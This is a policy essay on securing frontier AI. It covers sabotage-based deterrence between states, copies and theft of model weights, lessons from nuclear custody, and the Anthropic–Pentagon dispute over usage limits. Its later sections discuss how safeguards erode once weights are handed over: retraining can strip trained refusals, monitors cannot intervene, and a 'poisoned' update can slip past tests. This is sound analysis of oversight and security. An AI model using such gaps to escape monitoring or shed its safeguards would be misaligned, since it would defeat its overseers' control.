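*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that great powers would attack a rival's AI data centres, even in peacetime, if they feared what the centres were about to produce. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons against which its rivals had no defence, perhaps even escaping nuclear retaliation. It could also lose control of the system, which would threaten everyone. In the paper's account, rivals could not trust the state's promises, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. Knowing this, no state would dare to bid openly for dominance. The paper calls this balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual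 assured destruction.

Sabotage could start with covert tampering and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. States have sabotaged rivals' weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and US-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's.

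Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would invite such attacks, and they doubt that any site could be secure against a superpower. They are replying directly to Aschenbrenner, who wants the research moved to a protected government location. Their warning applies much less to the copies that the US government holds today, because a laboratory that runs a finished commercial model to study ageing plutonium is not making a bid for dominance.

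Critics have disputed most steps of the argument. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI improves gradually and no single advance obviously calls for an attack. A rival would also have to know what is happening inside the project, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the paper suggests.

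It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI, and a developer whose training run is damaged can resume from an earlier saved copy. If sabotage only delays a project, a rival that believes its survival is at stake may have to threaten targets beyond AI, and deterrence would then depend on the threat of punishment, which is dangerous.

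RAND political scientist Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also fears that the two would watch each other with near paranoia and might start a war over ambiguous evidence. He would prefer that they promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing and hardening their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack.

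Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the race itself creates most of these dangers. They argue that states would spy on and sabotage each other's projects anyway, so it is better to agree on steps of escalation and methods of verification. They suggest that fully automated AI research by a huge fleet of AI systems would be a usable red line. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work with vague limits, since no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody has defined precisely what would provoke retaliation.

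This reply is persuasive that a rival would have a motive for sabotage, but less persuasive that the sabotage would succeed, because the rival could lack the means. Even a failed attempt would endanger the people at the site and could start a larger conflict, so a government planning a central project should not take much comfort from the critics.

The two sides give opposite advice on protection. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a similar worry that if AI projects became immune to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could deter them only with the threat of missiles.

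If they are right, preventing theft could make destruction more likely. Wildeford and Delaney note that theft could let China keep up with the United States even if its own industry fell behind, which would give it less reason to attack. This does not mean developers should let China steal their models, because theft would still cause other harms. The worry applies mainly to a project that might produce superintelligence, and far less to protecting today's commercial models.

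### Spare copies against theft and destruction

Extra copies of the weights affect these two threats in opposite ways. They make theft more likely, as the risk model showed, but a saboteur who wants to eliminate the model has to destroy every copy. If each of *n* copies has the same independent chance *p* of falling to an attack, the two risks are

chance that a thief gets at least one copy = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

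chance that a saboteur destroys every copy = *p*ⁿ.

If *p* is 5%, a single copy carries a 5% risk of theft and a 5% risk of total loss. A second copy raises the risk of theft to 9.75% and lowers the risk of total loss to 0.25%. With three copies, the risk of theft is about 14% and the risk of total loss is roughly one in 8,000.

Extra copies protect against destruction less than the formula suggests, because attacks on different sites are rarely independent. For example, Iran hit two Amazon sites in the same country on the same morning. The risks to copies are closer to independent when the copies are far apart and on different networks.

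Backing up the weights also does little to protect a state's ability to use them. The weights fit on a set of drives, but running the model for an army or a country's businesses takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power. After the Gulf strikes, Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, which helped only because it had working data centres there. An attacker who wants to weaken a state's AI would therefore aim at chips and power supplies.

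A government copy of a widely used commercial model adds almost nothing to the weights' chance of survival, because the developer already runs the model in many buildings and the chance of losing every copy is tiny. The new copy still adds to the risk of theft. A second copy gives much more protection against loss to an unreleased model held at one or two sites, but stealing those weights would also do the most damage. An encrypted backup that nobody runs is a reasonable compromise, since it can survive an attack on the main site and is of little use to thieves without the key.

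### Would private ownership spare a laboratory?

Private ownership gives little protection from theft. CSIS reports that FBI officials have warned that China and other states are targeting American AI companies. These companies hold the original weights whether or not a government has a copy.

Private ownership would do little to reassure a rival that feared superintelligence, because the rival would care about what the system could do and whether Washington could take control of it in a crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja take much of their evidence from the heads of private companies, who talk openly about using AI to speed up AI research. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, already likens the leading laboratories to private nuclear facilities. State ownership might still make matters worse, because a rival could more easily read a government project as preparation for war.

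Iran's target list consisted of private companies, and its drones hit Amazon sites that no public evidence tied to military work. Private data centres are also vulnerable to such attacks. According to UNIDIR, their operators plan for hackers and natural disasters rather than missiles, and many sites are too large to hide and very expensive to defend. A government could station air defences near them without holding any weights.

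A private laboratory keeps its legal protection as a civilian site if it does no military work there. That protection matters most against an enemy that cares about the law and can tell how the site is used. RUSI notes that the big cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or say where they run each client's work, so an enemy would find it hard to check how a site is used. The secrecy that helps a company hide its weights from thieves also makes it harder to prove that a building has no military use.

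## What does government custody of nuclear weapons and materials show?

Proposals for a state AI project, such as Aschenbrenner's, often take nuclear weapons as their model, and the US-China commission borrowed the name of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US government has held nuclear weapons since 1945, long enough to see which threats state custody has and hasn't stopped.

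### Who owned the material and who held the weapons

Formal custody of nuclear material dates back to the first bomb. On 13 July 1945, three days before the first nuclear test, a general signed a receipt for the plutonium. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), that receipt transferred the material from the Los Alamos scientists to the Army.

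A year later, the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put civilians in charge. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five members appointed by the president, and gave it ownership of all fissile material in the country. This was material that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Existing owners received compensation. The Commission could let a hospital or a university laboratory possess small amounts, but only the Commission could own any, and no applicant could get enough for a bomb. The Commission also owned every plant that could produce enough for one.

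Private organisations could still run these plants under contract. They had to accept frequent inspections, follow the Commission's security rules and get its permission before subcontracting. Their employees could not see secret weapons data until the FBI had investigated them. The University of California ran Los Alamos for the government for about six decades. Triad, the contractor whose employees there are nearest to OpenAI's model, works under a modern version of this arrangement.

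At first the Commission held the finished weapons too, and the armed forces wanted them. In 1948 the military's liaison committee presented the Commission with a definition of custody that had six parts:

- keeping account of the weapons and their components
- protecting them in storage
- inspecting them
- repairing them
- making them available to troops for training
- making them available to scientists for study.

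The military argued that one chain of command should control both the troops and their weapons, and that soldiers would not trust a bomb they had never handled. The director of Los Alamos replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and that scientists learned how to improve the bombs by looking after them. President Harry Truman sided with the Commission that July. Its control over the weapons then weakened in stages.

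| Date | What the armed forces held | What the Commission kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Weapons for short exercises only | The whole stockpile |
| 1950 | Non-nuclear parts at overseas bases and on aircraft carriers | All the nuclear cores, in the United States |
| 1951 | A small number of complete weapons, sent to Guam | The other cores |
| 1952 (new policy) | Weapons overseas, and those needed at home for readiness | The rest of the stockpile |
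| 1959 | All weapons dispersed to the services' storage sites | A reserve |
| 1967 | All finished weapons | None |

The Commission's custody had become partly nominal before the first transfer. At one storage site, the Commission had 11 employees, while about 500 military personnel did the inspections and maintenance. At least one commissioner thought this custody was "an empty concept". By 1966 the Commission held only about 6% of the stockpile, at eight sites that belonged to the military, and giving up that share would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year.

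The military took over custody of nuclear weapons from civilians because the stockpile grew and the weapons had to be ready faster. In April 1947 the United States had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and a handful of civilians could look after them. By the autumn of 1966 military planners were projecting a stockpile of 31,864. Many warheads sat on missiles that had to be ready within minutes, and waiting for a civilian custodian to release them would have weakened deterrence. The transfers themselves are not in doubt, but this explanation comes from the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*, the Pentagon's own account of a dispute it won. Wellerstein (2018) notes in his archive entry on the history that censors removed many of its exact numbers.

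The design and manufacture of the weapons stayed outside the military. *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program* (Anders, Holl and colleagues, 1983) describes a 1953 agreement under which the Atomic Energy Commission developed and produced weapons to the Pentagon's specifications. The National Nuclear Security Administration has since inherited that role and, according to a Department of Defense handbook, still shares responsibility for safety and security with the department.

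### The return of private ownership

State ownership of fissile material lasted 18 years. By the early 1960s companies were building nuclear power stations but could not legally own the fuel inside them. President Lyndon Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the rule "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry".

In 1964 Congress deleted its earlier finding in law that government title to special nuclear material was essential to the common defence and security, according to the notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) also stated that nothing in it reduced the government's power to regulate the material, the plants or exports. A company could now own its fuel, but it still needed a licence and had to follow the Atomic Energy Commission's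 rules.

At the height of the Cold War, Congress concluded that the government could control dangerous nuclear material without owning it. That complicates the use of nuclear history to argue for state ownership of AI. However, the fuel in an ordinary power reactor is only slightly enriched and cannot be used as a bomb without much more work, and the government never gave up ownership of its weapons.

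### Locks that need a code

The Act had grown out of worry about American generals, but by the 1960s many of the weapons were at bases in allied countries, sometimes on allied aircraft. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). These locks, later known as permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code.

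Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things such a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. stop a mentally disturbed individual
2. meet the legal and political requirements for American control
3. stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or in battle
4. keep a weapon from working after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it.

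He thought the available equipment would probably stop a lone individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. It could not guarantee the fourth aim, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. Later versions came closer by disabling the weapon after too many wrong codes.

How much control a lock provides also depends on who has the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it, including the American officer stationed with the weapon, in which case control would be no tighter than before. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) accordingly counts hardware, procedures and security as parts of the control system.

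The nearest equivalent for model weights is encryption, with one organisation holding the file and another holding the key. A stolen file is useless without the key, which achieves Wiesner's fourth aim, but this protection lasts only until the chips decrypt the weights to run the model. An unlocked nuclear weapon can be used only once, whereas someone with enough access to an unlocked model can make a permanent copy that has no lock.

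### Counting plutonium and counting files

Custodians of fissile material also need to know whether any has gone missing. They measure what they have at regular intervals and calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If the staff measure 104.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for.

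The missing 0.8 kg may not have been stolen. Instruments are imprecise, and some plutonium sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste. If the balance has a standard error of 0.5 kg, a plant with no theft will still show a shortfall of 0.8 kg or more about one month in 18. But steady theft becomes easier to detect over time. After ten months at 0.8 kg a month, the total gap is 8 kg, roughly the amount that international inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. If the monthly errors are independent, the standard error of the total is only about 1.6 kg, so chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

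Even innocent errors in accounting for nuclear material add up over decades. In 1996 the Energy Department published an account of all the plutonium the United States had made or acquired from 1944 to 1994. Its records and its measurements differed by 2.8 tonnes. The department attributed the gap mainly to causes such as measurement error and material left in equipment, and nobody has shown that any of it was stolen.

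The same calculation cannot detect the copying of model weights. A laboratory that starts the month with one weights file, receives none, removes none and ends with one has 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0 files unaccounted for. The result is still zero if an employee copied the file during the month. Waiting longer doesn't help, because further thefts also leave the original in place. A checksum would confirm that nobody had altered the file, but would not show how many other people had it.

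An agency can still count the hard drives that hold the file and measure the data that leaves the building. It would notice a missing drive, but not one that someone had copied and put back. Suppose a site sends out 50 gigabytes of answers a day and its monitors would notice an extra 1%, or half a gigabyte. A thief who stayed just below that limit would need about 11 years to remove a two-terabyte file. The monitors would not catch an insider who carried the data out on a drive, so the site would also need searches at the door.

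### The spy at Los Alamos and the intruders at Y-12

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 as a member of the British team. The Army controlled the site, censored the mail and guarded the gates. Fuchs nonetheless gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which he had helped design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

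Fuchs took no plutonium, so the guards and the material accounts had nothing to detect. Vetting should have stopped him, but it failed because the Americans relied on the British, who had cleared him despite his communist past. He left Los Alamos shortly before Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, so his case does not show whether the FBI checks introduced by the Act would have worked. But later leaks suggest such checks were not enough either. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing information about several modern American warheads, although others disputed how much China had learned and where it came from.

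State custody of the nuclear material still slowed the Soviet Union down. Fuchs could pass on drawings, but the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract its own plutonium before it could build a bomb from them. Historians commonly estimate that the spies saved it a year or two.

What Fuchs stole is most like the know-how for training AI models, which a government copy of the weights does nothing to protect. Stealing the weights is worse in one way, because the thief gets the finished product and can skip the equivalent of building the reactor. A foreign state would still need enough chips to run the model widely, but it would not have to produce anything as hard to make as plutonium.

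A 2012 break-in at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium, exposed weaknesses in physical security. Before dawn on 28 July, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the outer wall of the storage building, where they hung banners, splashed blood on the wall and hammered at it. The Energy Department's inspector general found that some security cameras had been out of order, that guards had grown used to false alarms, and that one officer who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work.

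The intruders were amateurs on RAND's scale, the kind of attacker that even the lowest security level should withstand. They took no uranium and did not get inside the building, where they would have faced more barriers. The outer layers failed, more because of poor upkeep and complacent staff than weak technology. A government data centre with an isolated network and good alarms could fail in the same way if its staff had learned to ignore the alarms.

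The successes of nuclear custody are less visible. No one is publicly known to have stolen a complete American nuclear weapon or detonated one without authority, even though the government spread thousands of them around the world. Guards, locks and vetting probably explain much of this record, but a warhead is also heavy, hard to hide and hard to use. Model weights have none of these natural protections, so the same guards and vetting might protect them less well.

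### What could carry over to AI

Security **clearances** would be easy to apply to AI. The 1946 Act made FBI checks a condition of working with secret data, including for contractors' employees, and a similar rule could cover AI companies without giving the government a copy of the model weights. But American AI laboratories employ many foreign nationals, and the rule would exclude most of them because they usually cannot get a US clearance. Fuchs's case also shows the risk of accepting another organisation's vetting, as an agency might when a developer or cloud company sends it staff.

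Guarded sites would suit unreleased models, stored weights and the machines used for training. They are a poor fit for a commercial service that runs in many data centres at once. Nuclear plants did not face this problem because they did not have to serve millions of customers from where they stored uranium.

**Split authority** is perhaps the most promising feature. In 1950 the bomb casings went to England while the cores stayed in the United States, so nobody at the base could assemble a working weapon. An agency could likewise store encrypted weights while the developer kept the key. Split authority can work even when the user needs the weapon nearby. As late as 1969, National Guard units ran more than half of the active air defence missile units in the continental United States, according to the Department of Defense, but Guard members were not employees of the department and could not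 have custody of the nuclear warheads. A separate federal detachment at each site therefore controlled access to the plug that armed the warheads.

**Civilian control** carries over to model weights too, though it may not last. The 1946 Act gave nuclear weapons to civilians, and within 21 years the military had all of them. *Guarding the guardians*, a study of how civilian control of nuclear weapons evolved, treats where to deploy a weapon, and at what state of alert, as operational decisions. Such decisions steadily moved nuclear weapons towards the people who expected to fire them. If the Pentagon came to rely on a model for cyber defence, where seconds can matter, a civilian agency that held the weights would face the same pressure to hand them over. So would a developer that kept formal custody of a copy on a government site while officials did all the daily work, a position similar to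 that of the Commission's 11 employees among 500 soldiers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Fissile material is scarce because making it takes enormous plants. Anders and colleagues report that in January 1952 the National Security Council approved an expansion of those plants estimated to cost $4.9 billion. A thief can copy a stolen model as many times as storage allows, but can't multiply stolen plutonium. The advanced chips that run the models are more like uranium, since they are expensive, come from a few factories and can be counted. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states track these chips much as they track fissile material.

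The government also created the nuclear industry. When Congress claimed all fissile material in 1946, the Army had already paid for most of it, so there were few private owners to compensate. Frontier models come from companies that raised their own money, own their data centres and employ staff who could resign. Taking custody of a finished model would not give the government an organisation that could design the next one, as Los Alamos could with weapons.

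Finally, there was no mass market for atomic bombs, while frontier models already have hundreds of millions of users. That supports the view in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* that armies can buy AI from private producers, as they buy steel. Aschenbrenner could answer that today's products are a poor guide to superintelligence. If it is as powerful as he expects, the state might control it strictly despite its commercial uses. But the Boeing-style partnership he has in mind would still be much looser than the state monopoly of 1946.

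Some people who use the nuclear comparison draw on the licensing system instead of the weapons stockpile. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* is based on the international nuclear inspectorate and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, neither of which gives a home government custody of a developer's product. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American regimes, including nuclear security, and found that such regimes need a capable lead institution, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties, and that weakness in any of these leaves more gaps in security. An inspector with those powers can work at a privately owned site, as nuclear inspectors have done since the 1950s.

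The nuclear industry can apply different rules to reactor fuel and warheads because they are physically different, but the same AI weights can write advertising copy and look for flaws in an enemy's network. The closest equivalent to a warhead is a version that the military has trained further on classified data. No ordinary customer needs that version, and the government has a strong reason to keep it to itself.

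## What control does a developer lose when a government holds its weights?

After the sale, a company that runs its own model can still turn customers away, watch for misuse, update the model, correct faults or withdraw it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives examples in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and it shut down party-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse its model, Claude. Both steps depended on Anthropic's ability to see or block Claude's users. If someone else runs a copy of the weights, the developer often has to ask them to act.

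### The controls that survive a handover

The most detailed public account of such an arrangement comes from a lawsuit. Anthropic makes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025 through the platforms of partner companies. One partner is Palantir, a defence technology firm that hosts Claude inside secure military networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Anthropic's head of public sector work described the arrangement in a declaration to the court, and the government offered no evidence against it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records these facts:

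- Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. It cannot then access, alter or shut down that copy.
- Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor gives the prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.
- A model in use does not change. Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it.
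- The usage policy is purely a contract term, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

The table compares this with the developer's own service and with a copy on government hardware. The last column is an inference from who controls the machines, because the terms of the Los Alamos arrangement are not public. Encryption could let the developer keep some control in the cases shown in the last two columns.

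| Control | Developer serves the model | Cloud firm or contractor runs a copy in a classified network | Copy on government hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a customer | Can close the account | Can refuse to renew or to supply the next model, but the old copy still works | The same |
| Watching for misuse | Can log and filter requests | Depends on what the host and the government report | Depends on what the government reports |
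| Updating | Whenever it likes | Can offer a replacement, which others must approve | The same |
| Correcting a fault | Can change the model or its filters | Must wait for a report, then offer a fix | The same, and officials may try their own fix |
| Withdrawing the model | Can switch it off | Must ask the host and the government | Must ask the government |
| Keeping trained refusals | Yes | Until someone with access to the weights retrains the model | Until the government retrains it |

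By the time a copy is on a classified network, the developer has lost nearly every control that works in real time. A cloud firm that hosts the copy has its own contract with the developer and could refuse an order to copy or retrain the model, although a firm that depends on defence work might not want to refuse. If the copy moves to government hardware, officials can copy or retrain it without any outside company's cooperation.

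A developer's corrections also take longer to reach a model held by the government. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency. On a classified network, Anthropic might first have had to train a new model and wait for approval. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". OpenAI released a new version of its main model about every seven weeks between August 2025 and April 2026, according to Epoch AI's list. If each approval took four months, officials would be using a model two or three versions behind, which might still have faults that the developer had already fixed for everyone else.

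The refusals that a developer trains into a model are still there when a government receives the weights, but the government can weaken them by retraining the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that safeguards are easier to remove from models with public weights, and the same is true of a private copy if its holder can change the weights. A contract can forbid this, but the developer may never learn of a breach. Retraining for an innocent purpose can also weaken refusals by accident, so the Pentagon's plan to train commercial models on classified data might have this effect.

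### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the usage policy, which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. By January 2026 the policy's military version allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had accepted these terms. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

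In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two of them. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

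Amodei defended the restriction on mass surveillance on principle, and also argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of any person's life. He defended the restriction on fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models were not reliable enough to run them, though he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

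On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems and must be barred from certain contracts. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label the company a danger while also treating Claude as essential. Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

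The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that this ban would cover Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing power. They knew of no earlier case of an American company being designated this way. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and its negotiator with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

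OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within about a day of Trump's order. According to Endrias and Rozenshtein, OpenAI claimed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It also said that its contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Scientific American, however, reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand, then hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public. Amodei told his employees that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater", but he may have been biased because OpenAI had just taken his customer.

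Endrias and Rozenshtein argue that the contract language OpenAI published may tie its restrictions to existing law and Pentagon policy, both of which the government can change. If so, the government could loosen OpenAI's limits by changing the policy, but it would need Anthropic's agreement to remove Anthropic's limits. That would explain why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's red lines but not Anthropic's.

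### A kill switch or an "operational veto"?

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how much control Anthropic had over Claude. In an April court filing, Anthropic said that after deployment it had no visibility, no technical ability to control the model and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*. Michael had argued in a four-page memo on 2 March, the Pentagon's only analysis supporting the designation, that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

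The phrase "operational veto" covers several powers. The table lists them separately and gives the findings of the two courts that heard the dispute, a federal district court in California and the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

| Power the developer might have | What it would mean for security | What the courts found |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off or changing a model in use | The military could lose the model during an operation, and spies who broke into the developer might reach the classified copy | California: Anthropic has no such access |
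| Forbidding certain uses by contract | The model keeps working, but officials who ignore the limits risk a lawsuit and the loss of future versions | California: openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage |
| Building limits into the model before delivery | A new version might refuse a task, or misbehave in ways that tests miss | California: no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model. D.C. Circuit: the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build in unwanted limits |

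The government dropped its claim about live control during the case. On 17 March, Michael told the California court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

The lack of a kill switch was good for the security of military networks, because a kill switch would need some channel from the company into a classified system, and an intruder who took over Anthropic's computers could try to use that channel. But without the channel, Anthropic also cannot stop an official who breaks the rules or notice a spy using an official's login. In court, Anthropic had to stress how little power it had over its own model. Its two restrictions therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping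 its word.

Michael had a little more support for the contractual version of the claim. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told Pentagon officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. An officer facing a missile attack would have reason to worry about such a rule. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but he identified no attempt to stop it. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

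The remaining risk is a sabotaged update, which the government's lawyers called "model poisoning". Any supplier of an AI model could deliver one, since nobody can tell from the weights how a model will behave in every situation. The Pentagon tests each version, and the government gave the California court no evidence that its tests were inadequate. But that finding concerns only the evidence in one case, and tests can still miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Holding the weights helps somewhat, because the government can reject a suspicious update and keep running the version it has already tested.

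The government's account of its ban also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the Justice Department said that the designation challenged in the California court would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, where a saboteur could do a lot of damage. Officials were also discussing with Anthropic how to use its Mythos model, and news reports in April said that the NSA had begun deploying it.

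### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She held that the law was aimed at covert acts and did not cover a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

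The law before the D.C. Circuit, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The court upheld that designation two to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

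Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions is not a supply chain risk under this law (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", while Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, described the model as "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

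The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, because the two laws define the risk differently. It rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, which Lin had accepted. But Lin was judging a wider set of measures, including Trump's order to every agency. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, while other federal agencies can still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

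The court's majority counted trained refusals, which are the main safeguard that still works once a copy is on a classified network, as manipulation of the product. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a future defence secretary could try the same argument against any of them. The secretary would still have to find a significant risk and meet the law's other conditions.

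### A military that needs a supplier's consent

The Pentagon's worry about dependence is reasonable even if its memo was poor. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought the designation unlawful, and Rozenshtein filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they accept that a supplier able to restrict uses during military operations creates "a single point of failure". Thayer, who supported the government in court, argues its case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

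The D.C. Circuit put similar weight on the military's needs when it refused in April to suspend the designation. In the order, which MeriTalk quotes, the court compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtained vital AI during an active conflict.

The danger this dependence creates is a separate question. Kahn told Scientific American that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, with no connection to weapons. A source close to Palantir said that swapping one model for another was simple. Rebuilding the tools around Claude and retraining the people who had learned its quirks would take longer. Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. With a copy of the weights, the government could keep the old model available during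 such a change.

But the Pentagon already had most of that protection. Anthropic could not switch off the deployed model, and Amodei had offered to keep it available for as long as a transition required. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Endrias and Rozenshtein, American strikes on Iran used Anthropic's technology hours after Trump announced the ban. The military needed Anthropic's consent mainly to get the next model and to keep using the current one legally. Holding the weights would not secure the next model, so the Pentagon's agreements with several competing suppliers protect it better in the long run.

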